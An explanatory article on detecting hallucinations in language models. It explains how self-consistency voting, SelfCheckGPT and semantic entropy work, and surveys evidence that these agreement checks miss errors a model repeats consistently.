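# Detecting errors that consistency and self-agreement checks cannot catch

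## What do agreement checks measure?

An agreement check is any test that treats agreement among several answers as a sign that the answer is right. Researchers apply these checks to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because the models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, called hallucinations. In the simplest version, a user asks a model the same question ten times and trusts the answer if all ten replies match. Agreement checks are attractive because nobody has to know the right answer, search a database or look inside the model.

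The main agreement checks date from 2022 to 2024 and are still standard in 2026. *Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes repeated sampling as the dominant approach to detection without outside resources, and *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of six detection methods, includes a five-sample agreement score. Both papers are evidence about research practice, but commercial use is harder to judge. For example, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends one of these checks as a safety gate for medical work, but a recommendation doesn't show how many hospitals use it.

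All of these checks measure how concentrated a model's answers are, not whether the answers are true. People who use them to detect errors assume that concentration and truth are linked, which holds for some kinds of error but not others.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it assigns a probability to each token that could come next, given the question and the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence:

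p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | s₁, x) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) × …

Here x is the question and s₁, s₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer. For any question, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers. We can sample from this distribution, but we can't write it out in full because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length.

In sampling, the software picks the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns, then appends it and repeats. The same question can get a different answer with a new random seed (the number that starts the random number generator). Greedy decoding instead takes the most probable token at every step, so it gives essentially the same answer each time.

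Temperature controls how far sampling strays from greedy decoding. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a question has three one-word answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 1 they stay the same. At T = 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and as T approaches zero the first answer's probability approaches one. Temperature therefore changes how consistent a model looks without changing what it learned in training, so any report of agreement needs to state the temperature used.

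*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses a simple example to show why a spread of answers can indicate error. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on a great deal of text about Messi will probably put most of the probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so whichever one is sampled is likely to be wrong. Facts that appear often in the training text produce a peaked distribution, while invented ones come from a flat distribution.

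### Voting on the answer

The first of the three checks began as a way to get better answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before its answer. They sampled 40 such chains per question at temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7, discarded the reasoning, and returned the most common final answer. They called this method self-consistency, a term that now also means the share of samples that give the most common answer.

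In one example from Wang and colleagues, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. Greedy decoding gave the wrong answer, 40 miles. Two sampled chains gave the correct answer, 25 miles. One computed 60 − 20 − 15, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Wang and colleagues hypothesised that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer even when they differ, while mistakes lead to many different answers.

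On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. Weighting each vote by the probability of its reasoning chain, adjusted for length, made almost no difference (74.1 percent), because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions. The right answer can win without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an answer the model reaches 30 percent of the time will still win if the wrong answers are spread across many alternatives.

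But a vote always returns an answer, whether or not it is correct. For UL2-20B, the weakest of the four models in the study, voting raised accuracy on the same problems from 4.1 to 7.3 percent, so the most common answer was still wrong on more than nine questions in ten.

Wang and colleagues found that the winning answer's share of the votes correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, and proposed treating a low share as a warning that the answer may be wrong. That correlation is across all the questions together, so it is little help in judging the ones on which every reasoning chain agrees.

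### Checking a passage sentence by sentence

Voting needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers, so it does not work for a biography, which has no final answer to count. Manakul and colleagues built SelfCheckGPT for this case. They generated the passage under test at temperature 0, drew 20 more samples from the same prompt at temperature 1, and compared each sentence of the original passage with all 20. A sentence scores near 0 if the samples support it and near 1 if they do not.

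They tried five ways of making the comparison. The most accurate one prompts a language model, once per sample, to judge whether the sample supports the sentence. A "yes" counts 0, a "no" counts 1, anything else counts 0.5, and the score is the average. If 14 of the 20 samples support a sentence and six do not, it scores 0.3. Another variant needs less computation. It uses a natural language inference classifier, a small model trained to judge whether one text implies or contradicts another, and averages the probability of contradiction. The remaining three use similarity of wording, answers to multiple-choice questions written from the sentence, or word counts. The word-count variant, which scores a sentence by its rarest word across the samples, was the best of these three at spotting false sentences.

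For the test, OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people, and annotators judged 73 percent of the 1,908 sentences to be at least partly false. Manakul and colleagues scored the methods by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes how many flagged sentences are really false and how many false ones get flagged. The best variant scored 93.4 and GPT-3's own token probabilities at most 87.5, but random flagging would score 73 because 73 percent of the sentences are false. A harder version of the test shows more clearly that disagreement among samples is a moderate signal. The task was to find the entirely invented sentences in articles that were not invented from start to finish, and the best variant scored 53.2, against 38.9 for token probabilities and 29.7 for chance.

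### Semantic entropy

The third check deals with a nuisance that affects free-form answers of any length. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with one meaning, and a program that counts strings will see disagreement where there is none. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed grouping answers by meaning first and only then measuring the spread. Their measure of spread is entropy:

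H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the probability of the k-th meaning and the sum runs over all meanings. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one meaning has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. In their example, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "Rome" and "London" at probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which gives 0.94 nats. Replace "Rome" with "It's Paris" and the entropy over strings is still 0.94, but over meanings, now at 0.9 and 0.1, it drops to 0.33.

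Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues published the fuller version in *Nature* in 2024, under the title "Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy".

1. Sample ten answers to the question at temperature 1. Separately, take one answer at a temperature of 0.1. This is the answer whose correctness is at stake.
2. Group the ten by mutual entailment: two answers share a group if each implies the other, given the question. The program takes the answers one at a time, compares each with one member of every existing group, and opens a new group if none fits.
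3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale them to sum to one, and compute the entropy.

Companies often hide token probabilities from users, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested a discrete version, in which pₖ is the fraction of samples in group k. It performed about as well as the version that uses token probabilities.

The grouping step also introduces errors. Kuhn and colleagues compared their entailment classifier with hand labels for 300 answers and found it right 92.7 percent of the time on one question set and 95.5 percent on another. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post from OATML, their group at Oxford, describes a case in which the program hid a disagreement by merging "brain" and "central nervous system", although the question was which of them encephalitis inflames. In another case, it created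 a false disagreement by separating answers that gave an exact date from answers that gave only the year.

### Ten samples, worked through

Farquhar and colleagues mention the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?", a cancer drug that acts on a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. Suppose a model answers it ten times: six samples name G12C, three name G12D and one names G12V. The discrete version gives

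H = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

If all ten samples name G12C, they form one group with p = 1, and the entropy is zero because log 1 = 0. The entropy is also zero if all ten name G12D, which is wrong. The formula uses only the proportion of samples in each group, so swapping the groups' names doesn't change the result, even when it changes which group is correct.

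| Split of ten samples over meanings | Share of the most common answer | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.23 |
| all different | 0.1 | 2.30 |

Vote share depends only on how many answers match the most common one, while entropy also depends on how the remaining answers are divided. As a result, a 5–5 split is more suspicious than a 6–3–1 split by vote share but less suspicious by entropy. When the answers are unanimous, however, both scores indicate complete agreement.

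Ten samples also give only an estimate of the spread. A model that produces a second answer 10 percent of the time will still give the first answer all ten times in about 35 percent of attempts (0.9 to the tenth power). An entropy of zero therefore means only that the ten samples showed no disagreement. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, treat this as a problem of statistical estimation. They combined the counts with the probabilities of the sampled sentences and matched the original method's detection quality with 59 percent of the samples. This lowers the cost, but the method still estimates the spread of the model's answers.

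### How researchers score a detector

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

If three right answers have entropies of 0, 0 and 0.33, and two wrong answers have entropies of 0.90 and 0, there are six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer at 0.90 ranks above all three right ones, for 3 points. The wrong answer at 0 ties with two of them, for half a point each, and ranks below the third, for none. The total is 4 out of 6, an AUROC of 0.67. Without the unanimous wrong answer, the AUROC would be 1. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *TrAC* that vote share cannot rank one answer above another once all the samples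 agree.

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method, semantic entropy, on six models and five question sets covering trivia, biology, web searches and school maths. Over the 30 combinations, it averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings, 0.698 for prompting the model to judge whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state. OATML estimates that the method takes roughly ten times as much computing as a plain answer.

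An AUROC of 0.79 is an average over the mix of errors in the test set. A detector can score 0.79 even if it detects one kind of error very well and another no better than chance.

### The errors that semantic entropy was built for

Farquhar and colleagues explicitly targeted confabulations, their term for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. A model that names G12C on one run and G12D on the next is confabulating.

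The Nature paper distinguishes the errors its method targets from similar-looking errors with other causes. A model may be consistently wrong because its training text contained a common misconception. It may produce falsehoods because training rewarded them. Its reasoning may also fail systematically, or fail to carry over to a new setting. The paper says the method does not guarantee factuality, because it does not help when outputs are systematically bad. Farquhar was blunter in the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Later work documenting this failure therefore measured a limitation that the method's inventors had already disclosed.

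Farquhar and colleagues argued that confabulations were a principal source of error in practice, which would make the exclusion of other errors matter less. Their indirect evidence was that semantic entropy, which can catch only arbitrary errors, still beat methods that could in principle catch other kinds too. I would not rely heavily on this evidence, for two reasons. The models were small or mid-sized for their time, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The experimenters also withheld the reference passages that came with some of the questions, with the stated aim of inducing confabulations, so the test would contain many arbitrary errors.

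*Confabulation* now has two nearly opposite meanings. Works such as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* still use the 2024 meaning. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a wrong answer that survives every rephrasing, change of instruction and sampling setting, and calls an error that some equivalent prompt corrects a "semantic illusion". Yarin Gal was also the senior author of the Nature paper that gave the 2024 definition. "Arbitrary error" and "systematic error" are safer terms. A systematic error has a stable cause, so it recurs when someone asks the question again.

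### Self-consistent errors and shared errors

A stable cause is hard to observe directly, so researchers need a definition they can apply to outputs. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) take the model's greedy answer and 15 samples at temperature 0.5. When the greedy answer is wrong, they call the error self-consistent if all 16 answers mean the same thing by the mutual-entailment test, and inconsistent if at least one sample differs in meaning.

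The line between the two classes depends on the sampling settings and on what varies between attempts. More samples or a higher temperature would move some errors from the first class to the second. Tan and colleagues repeat the same question, whereas Kim and colleagues also reword it, using up to 30 paraphrases, and find that their labels stabilize after about ten. A wrong answer can stay the same through 15 repetitions of a question but change when the question is reworded. Tan and colleagues would class it as a self-consistent error, while Kim and colleagues would class it as a semantic illusion.

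Agreement checks can also poll several models instead of one. These checks can miss shared errors, where two or more models give the same wrong answer. A model may repeat a mistake in every sample that no other model makes, and two models may share a wrong answer that each gives only some of the time. In one comparison by Tan and colleagues, Meta's Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on just 9.6 percent of the questions where Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

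## Why does asking again miss a stable error?

An agreement check measures only how much a model's answers vary. If the answers to two questions vary equally, the check gives both questions the same score, even if the model is right about one and wrong about the other.

Suppose that on question A a model gives the right answer 97 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 3 percent, and that on question B the percentages are reversed. Ten samples will all agree about 74 percent of the time (0.97 to the tenth power) on either question, and any other split, such as 9–1, is as likely on A as on B. Any threshold on vote share or semantic entropy is therefore exactly as likely to flag B as A, and the AUROC over many such pairs is 0.5.

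Drawing more samples does not help detect a stable error. In their Nature paper, Farquhar and colleagues note that as the number of samples grows, the discrete version of semantic entropy converges on the value set by the model's probabilities. That value is 0.135 nats for both A and B, so even a thousand samples would only give a more precise estimate of the same number.

A program could separate A from B if it recognised B's usual answer as a known myth, but it would then be relying on outside knowledge, not agreement. Rewording the questions might also separate them, but if B's error persists, agreement still cannot distinguish the two.

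### Why the scores still work on average

Right answers tend to be more stable than wrong ones, so agreement is useful. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. When asked repeatedly, it gives the same answer every time on 80 percent of those questions, but on only 30 percent of the ones it gets wrong. It is then unanimous on 56 right answers and 9 wrong ones. If a user trusts only unanimous answers, 86 percent of the answers they trust will be right, compared with 70 percent of all answers, but they will still accept 9 of the model's 30 errors.

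Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for this tendency in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They ran more than 650 experiments on models from four families. They drew 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and compared the most common answer's share with how often it was right. Base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. For example, when the most common answer had a 70 percent share, it was right about 70 percent of the time.

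The reasoning is that training should remove any easy source of prediction error. If a model gave its top answers 70 percent probability but they were right only 60 percent of the time, it could predict its training text better by lowering that probability. To make this correction, the model must estimate the distribution of its answers before it starts writing. That is hard when it reasons at length before answering, and base models that used chain-of-thought on maths problems were poorly calibrated. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a weak plurality.

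Calibration is a property of groups of questions. If a perfectly calibrated model gives its top answer in 90 percent of samples on each of 1,000 questions, about 100 of those top answers are wrong. The wrong answers have the same vote share as the right ones, so the user can estimate how many errors there are but can't use vote share to identify which answers are wrong.

### Voting amplifies whatever the model favours

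The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the arithmetic of majority votes in 1785. If an odd number n of voters choose independently between two options, and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n.

| Number of votes | Majority right if p = 0.6 | Majority right if p = 0.4 |
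|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Repeated samples from one model fit the independence assumption well, because each uses fresh random numbers. But p has to be the chance of a right answer on the particular question, which can differ greatly from the model's average accuracy. If a model has p = 0.6 on every question, a majority vote over 25 samples raises its accuracy from 60 to 85 percent. If it is instead always right on 60 percent of questions and always wrong on the rest, its accuracy stays at 60 percent however many samples are taken.

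With more than two possible answers, a vote over enough samples returns the model's most probable answer. Voting therefore removes errors that come from the randomness of sampling, but makes an error more certain if the most probable answer is wrong.

### Spread within a model and doubt about the model

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a standard introduction to two kinds of uncertainty that bear on this problem. In the traditional account, aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, and learning more cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more information can reduce it.

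One common formula imagines a set of plausible models and splits the total uncertainty in two:

total entropy = average entropy within each model + disagreement between models

The within-model term counts as aleatoric and the disagreement as epistemic. Suppose there are two equally credible models, one of which always answers that Sotorasib targets G12C while the other always answers G12D. Each has zero entropy, but their pooled answers split evenly, which gives 0.69 nats, all of it from disagreement. Someone who samples only the G12D model will measure zero and see no sign of trouble. (If both models answered G12D, both terms would be zero.)

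Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, treat variation among one model's samples as aleatoric uncertainty and doubt about the choice of model as epistemic. These labels are convenient for describing the blind spot, but they are contested. A model that answers G12C in some samples and G12D in others lacks a fact that has a definite answer, so in the traditional account the variation is epistemic. Farquhar and colleagues did not try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, and attributed the errors they detect to a lack of knowledge. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) classifies wrong answers by the tone of their reasoning, as epistemic if it is assertive and aleatoric if it hedges.

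Formal definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models that make opposite predictions. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by how much the models disagree, but near its minimum if measured by how many models remain plausible.

Another, more basic obstacle is that a model's probabilities do not show whether its uncertainty comes from randomness or from missing knowledge. A 50–50 forecast could describe a fair coin or a yes-or-no fact the model never learned. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question and showing it one answer while it predicts the other. One toss of a fair coin does not help predict the next, but one correct answer to a factual question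 determines the other. How much the first answer improves the prediction therefore measures the uncertainty due to missing knowledge. However, most datasets have only one answer per question, and *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a model trained to predict pairs from such data can estimate only the total of the two kinds of uncertainty.

### Where stable errors come from

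The most familiar possible cause of stable errors is false training text. A model learns how often claims appear in its training text, so if most passages on a subject repeat a myth, the myth becomes its most probable answer. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) compared TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, with Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. They called an answer stable if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt led to the same choice at least 80 percent of the time. Accuracy was similar on the two sets, but most errors on TruthfulQA were stable, while far more of the errors on Med-HALT were random.

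This is what one would expect if misconceptions cause stable errors, but Ganesh and colleagues varied the prompts differently on the two benchmarks. They shuffled the worked examples for TruthfulQA and the answer options for Med-HALT, so some of the instability on Med-HALT may be sensitivity to option order. They also did not trace individual errors back to training text.

Stable errors may also come from training that rewards guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Under such grading, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1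 − t) points for each error, so that guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer would lose nine points.

This explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why it gives the same answer every time. The leading example from Kalai and colleagues is an unstable error, which an agreement check would have caught. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong.

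But the same grading also favours repetition. Suppose a model has three possible answers, with a 40, 30 and 30 percent chance of being right. If it picks among them in those proportions, it will be right 34 percent of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²). If it always gives the top answer, it will be right 40 percent of the time. Training that maximises the score should therefore push a model towards one fixed guess, even when that guess is more likely to be wrong than right.

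*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, concentrates probability in this way. It compared five base models with their post-trained versions on about 22,000 factual questions and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The base models made between 38 and 104 each, and the post-trained versions between 560 and 2,061. Confident right answers also became more common, but not by nearly as much. In Qwen3-8B, the share of confident answers that were wrong rose from 2.6 to 25.6 percent. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to the questions behind the post-trained models' confident errors, 68 percent of the errors came back as the same wrong name.

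They attribute much of the problem to preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The standard loss for a pair is −log σ(βΔ), where Δ measures how far training has shifted probability towards the preferred answer, β is a constant and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. This loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so training always favours a larger Δ, even if the model has learned nothing relevant to the choice. Nakkiran and colleagues found a matching pattern in three versions of Mistral-7B. The version trained on preferences was badly calibrated, while the base model and a version trained only on example answers were better calibrated.

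The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the rise to changes in the models' weights. But when they removed the chat formatting from Llama-3-8B's prompts, its confident errors fell from 637 to 108, compared with 18 for the base model, so formatting accounts for most of the increase in Llama-3-8B, at least. The paper also gives different counts for post-trained Qwen3-8B, 1,768 in one experiment and 924 in another.

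Finally, a model may misread the question in the same way every time, though the evidence for this is limited. Kalai and colleagues suggest that an unusual question, such as whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, may cause some models to err, but they offer this as an illustration, not an experiment. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. This is probably partly because the model receives the word as tokens (D/EEP/SEE/K) rather than letters. A related model that spelled the word out in its reasoning correctly counted one D.

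*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) reports a larger test of errors that start in the input. A language model rewrote the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to include plausible falsehoods, and three models given these passages often answered wrongly with great consistency. The models were misled and did not misread the passages, but resampling fails in both cases because every sample starts from the same faulty input.

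### Does Semantic Energy escape the argument?

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, tried to overcome the blind spot by using logits, the raw scores a model computes for each possible next token. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, which discards their overall level. With only two possible tokens, for example, logits of 12 and 8 give probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and so do logits of 5 and 1. Ma and colleagues argue that the lost level carries information, because earlier work on other kinds of model found higher logits on inputs that resembled the training data.

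Their method samples several answers and groups them by meaning, as semantic entropy does. The uncertainty of a group is then

U = −(1/n) Σᵢ (average logit of the tokens in answer i),

where n is the number of samples and the sum runs over the answers in the group. High logits give a low U, which they borrow a term from physics to call low energy.

The argument does not strictly apply to Semantic Energy. Questions A and B could have identical answer probabilities but different logits, and U could then differ between them. But two questions can also have the same logits, and then the same argument applies. How much the method gains depends on how well logits track correctness.

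Ma and colleagues tested Semantic Energy with two models and two question sets, using only questions where all the sampled answers had the same meaning. Semantic entropy is zero on every such question, so its AUROC is necessarily 0.5, the same as chance. Semantic Energy's AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.67 across the four combinations of model and question set, with an average of 0.63. The hardest combination was Qwen3-8B on a set of Chinese factual questions, where 44 percent of the unanimous answers were wrong and the AUROC was 0.67. Semantic Energy is therefore better than chance at identifying which unanimous answers to trust, but it is still a weak guide.

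It is also unclear how much of the signal comes from the level of the logits. Token probabilities can differ between two questions even when the sampled answers to each all agree. Ma and colleagues compared their method only with semantic entropy, which ignores those differences when all the answers fall into one group. They concede that logits are not strictly energies. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the training loss unchanged, so training does not directly tie their level to confidence, and any link arises indirectly, for example from how the network was initialised.

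Ma and colleagues describe their score as capturing epistemic uncertainty, but they compute it without using another model. The score extracts more of the signal from the model that made the error, and that signal may be faint. Huang and colleagues traced how answers form across the layers of Mistral-7B and found that confident wrong answers settle late in the network, much as confident right ones do. Tan and colleagues also found that self-consistent errors were harder to distinguish from right answers than other errors were, even for classifiers trained on the model's internal states.

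## How common are consistent errors, and how badly do detectors miss them?

Resampling misses stable errors, so it matters how common they are. Tan and colleagues counted them in five Qwen2.5 models, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four Llama models, from 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (trivia). They counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 samples repeated it.

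Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of errors as models get larger. Suppose a small model makes 400 inconsistent errors and 100 self-consistent ones, while a larger model makes 100 of each. The larger model makes fewer errors overall, but resampling misses half of them, compared with a fifth of the small model's.

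The share is harder to estimate in practice because Tan and colleagues plot their counts without stating percentages, and other researchers use different cut-offs. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes a test with three extra answers per question. All three repeated the original mistake for four of nine errors by a DeepSeek model and two of eight by Anthropic's Sonnet. Both counts are tiny, and three matching samples are much more likely than 15. Huang and colleagues found that 68 percent of confident errors came back unchanged, but confident errors were only about a tenth of their post-trained models' wrong answers. A quarter to a half is a reasonable guess for short factual questions, though the evidence is thin.

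### Scores on the two kinds of error

Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of detector on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters:

- Token probability averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in the answer.
- P(True) asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability it gives to "true".
- Semantic entropy uses ten samples at temperature 0.5.
- A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to recognise errors from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

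Each combination of model and question set had two test sets. In one, every wrong answer was a self-consistent error, and in the other, every wrong answer was an inconsistent error. The two test sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones. The table shows the average AUROC over the eight combinations, with the range in brackets.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors only | Self-consistent errors only |
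|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 (0.82–0.92) | 0.46 (0.36–0.54) |
| Token probability | 0.75 (0.65–0.86) | 0.56 (0.46–0.63) |
| P(True) | 0.79 (0.67–0.85) | 0.66 (0.53–0.75) |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.89 (0.86–0.92) | 0.75 (0.69–0.79) |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.91 (0.86–0.96) | 0.81 (0.75–0.86) |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy is the best at detecting inconsistent errors and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. The probes do only slightly worse on self-consistent errors by comparison, and adding a second model's hidden states raised their scores. But Tan and colleagues trained the probes for self-consistent errors on other self-consistent errors. The probes would not normally have this advantage in use, because a developer would probably train on whatever mix of errors was available.

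### Why a test set of stable errors gives scores below 0.5

The low score for semantic entropy follows largely from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. If every wrong answer in a test set has zero entropy, no wrong answer can rank as more suspect than a right one. Each wrong answer ties with the right answers that also have zero entropy, for half a point, and ranks below all the others, for nothing. This gives

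AUROC = u/2,

where u is the share of right answers on which all the samples agree. If u is 90 percent, the AUROC is 0.45. It can't exceed 0.5, even for a detector that catches every other kind of error. (Two of the eight measured scores are slightly above 0.5. This is probably because the entropy came from ten samples and the sorting from 15, or because some versions of the formula don't give exactly zero when all the answers share a meaning.)

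Such a test shows where resampling fails, but not how useful it is on the mix of errors that users actually meet. For a mixed test set with the same right answers, the AUROC is a weighted average:

AUROC = w × (score on self-consistent errors) + (1 − w) × (score on inconsistent errors),

where w is the share of errors that are self-consistent. With the averages in the table, semantic entropy would score about 0.84 if a tenth of the errors were self-consistent, 0.76 if three tenths were, and 0.67 if half were.

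*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84 for semantic entropy on five ordinary question sets, which cover trivia, reading comprehension, web searches, school maths and biology. Semantic entropy does much worse on some subjects, even when the errors have not been sorted first. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, while probes scored 0.77 to 0.92. Entropy averaged 0.115 nats for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, so the samples nearly always agreed in both cases. Choosing semantic entropy for its results on trivia would therefore give little protection against popular misconceptions.

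Huang and colleagues report that the AUROC of semantic entropy falls from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on post-trained ones. I am cautious about the second figure because it accompanies an experiment that resampled only the confident errors. If the AUROC also covers only those errors, selection explains at least part of the fall.

### High agreement on hard questions

A user who trusts answers above some level of agreement needs to know how often those answers are wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured this with 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course had collected for an assignment. They used three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from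 0 to 999.

Ding compared the share of samples that gave the most common answer with whether that answer was right. The rank correlation was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. The most striking result came from the full-size GPT-4.1 on GPQA, where at least 80 percent of samples agreed in 77 percent of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases.

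That error rate is only four percentage points below the overall rate, since GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong in 52 percent of all cases. In the remaining cases, without high agreement, it must have been wrong about 65 percent of the time. Agreement was more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, whose high-agreement answers were wrong 36 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent overall. With chain-of-thought prompting, the figures were 28 and 42 percent.

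Lucky guesses explain part of the weakness. Suppose a model knows some answers and guesses evenly among the four options on the other questions. A quarter of its guesses will be right, and nothing in its output can distinguish them from the wrong guesses. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, uses this model to estimate the share of questions a model really knows:

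K = (a − c)/(1 − c),

where a is its accuracy and c is the accuracy of pure guessing. Google's Gemma-3-12B got 39 percent of GPQA questions right, so it knew about 18 percent of the answers, and more than half of its right answers were luck. Under the same assumption, no confidence signal from its output could score above 0.74, and agreement scored 0.61.

GPT-4.1 had 48 percent accuracy, which gives a K of about 31 percent, but its samples reached 80 percent agreement in 77 percent of cases. If the guessing model is roughly right, most of those high-agreement answers were repeated guesses.

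### Do the letters matter?

A model may also repeat an answer because it favours a position in the list of options. Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions, with the correct answers spread evenly over the letters A to D. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini answered each question 50 times in each of three orders, the original and two shuffled ones. GPT-4.1-mini chose the same option text in all three orders on only 35 percent of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 56 percent. Both models chose D about 15 or 16 percent of the time, whichever option was listed there.

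Much of the agreement on GPQA therefore depends on the order of the answer options. Shuffling the options is an easy way to expose these errors, but it only works for multiple-choice questions.

Accuracy also fell after shuffling, from 50 to 29 percent for GPT-4.1-mini and from 46 to 39 percent for GPT-4.1. This is harder to interpret because the correct answers were already balanced across the letters, so a preference for certain letters should not by itself lower average accuracy. With 48 questions, some of the fall may be chance, and Ding notes that the confidence intervals overlap.

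### How far Ding's result extends

Some errors in the audit were clearly not sampling noise. On 28 percent of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every person who ran the question, meaning at least 80 percent of the samples agreed and at most 30 percent were right. But an average of only 2.5 people ran each question under each condition, so "every person" often means two or three. Ding also found that some GPQA questions seem to be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, which would make a right answer look like a stable error.

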